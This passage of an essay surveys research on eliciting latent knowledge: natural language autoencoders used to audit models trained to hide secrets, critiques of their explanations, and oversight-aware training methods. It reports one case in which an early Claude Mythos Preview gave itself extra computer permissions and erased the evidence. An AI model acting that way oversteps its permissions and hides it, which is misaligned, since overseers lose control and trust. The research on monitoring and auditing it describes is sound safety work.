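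This is a real case of obtaining, without human labels, latent knowledge that a model was trained to conceal, but it is far from a solution to ELK. The auditor failed at least 85% of the time, and in practice nobody could tell such a failure from a model with nothing to hide. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. And because the researchers built the NLA from the model they were auditing, the verbalizer may have relied partly on its own memory of the invented study, not just on the activation it was given.

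The secret was also something people had already written down in English, whereas ARC's harder cases involve facts that have no simple counterpart in human concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model may hold some information in a form it can't express in language, such as a hidden trigger that mechanistic tools can detect but the model can't describe.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested another way of finding secrets, using models trained to conceal a word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the secretive model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. This method needs an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. The predictor in the ELK report has no such copy, because it learned its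 secrets while learning to predict.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Critics soon pointed out that an explanation can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, just as a fingerprint can identify a person without describing them.

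An experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly showed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

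This is a new form of the difficulty ARC described on paper. Training rewards something people can measure, and at least two kinds of explanation score well on it. Here the imperfect explanations don't simulate a human, which suggests that the general problem can arise in ways other than the one ARC described.

Researchers have begun to test individual claims more strictly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes built from templates to compute exactly what each activation should contain, then checks each claim against that content. This is more informative than a single reconstruction score. But the paper doesn't test whether the explanation describes what the model goes on to do with the information, which ARC's informal tests for knowledge do cover.

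Despite these problems, NLAs are now common in audits of models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward work of this kind. The team is concerned that more of what models do will be missing from their written reasoning, and the newest Claude model, Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. When Anthropic introduced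 NLAs in May, it described them as too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training and said its researchers try to confirm the explanations by independent methods before fully trusting them.

This caution seems right, because an explanation that mentions tampering is much more useful than one that mentions nothing suspicious. It gives people a reason to investigate, and they can often confirm what it says by other means, as with the Russian answers. ARC's emergency plan relied on the same asymmetry, since a single reporter's alarm was enough to treat a plan as problematic. But the vault's owner also needs to know when a plan is safe, and NLAs can't yet assure them of that.

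### What the experimenters took from ARC

Some of this research clearly began with the ELK report. EleutherAI, an AI research group, credits Christiano and colleagues with identifying the problem, and built its own project on CCS. CCS itself is less closely connected to the report, and Burns and colleagues could probably have invented it without ARC. They thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for discussions and cite the report, but say they were motivated by models repeating common misconceptions and learning to say whatever human raters approve of. They present ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one that researchers can make progress on with current models.

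NLAs draw more on earlier interpretability research than on ARC's list of training strategies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023. Soares had discussed ELK through an imaginary conversation featuring Greenblatt, so people interested in ELK were considering similar designs. But this doesn't show that the idea came from ARC's report.

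Theory was more clearly useful for finding out what was wrong with a method that seemed to work. CCS had beaten the models' own answers on average, and more tests of the same kind would probably have kept confirming it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorem about arbitrary properties motivated the "Banana" experiment. They first worked out on paper what else would satisfy the loss, as the breaker does, then built a case where that would happen and tested it on a real model. The experiment needed only a small change to an existing dataset.

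*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses ARC's ideas more directly, starting from the direct translator and the human simulator. During training, the model receives information about the quality of the oversight, which ranges from poor to good. After training, people ask it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The method assumes that the model will simulate its evaluators, and aims to make it simulate one who can't be fooled.

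In 2021, ARC's breaker pointed out that even the most thorough evaluator who thinks in human concepts would miss an attack based on unknown physics. Experimenters can't build that case today, but they can build a weaker version. They could train a model with evaluators who know up to 60 of a camera's 100 flaws, ask it for the ideal evaluator's judgment, and see whether it reports tampering that uses the other 40.
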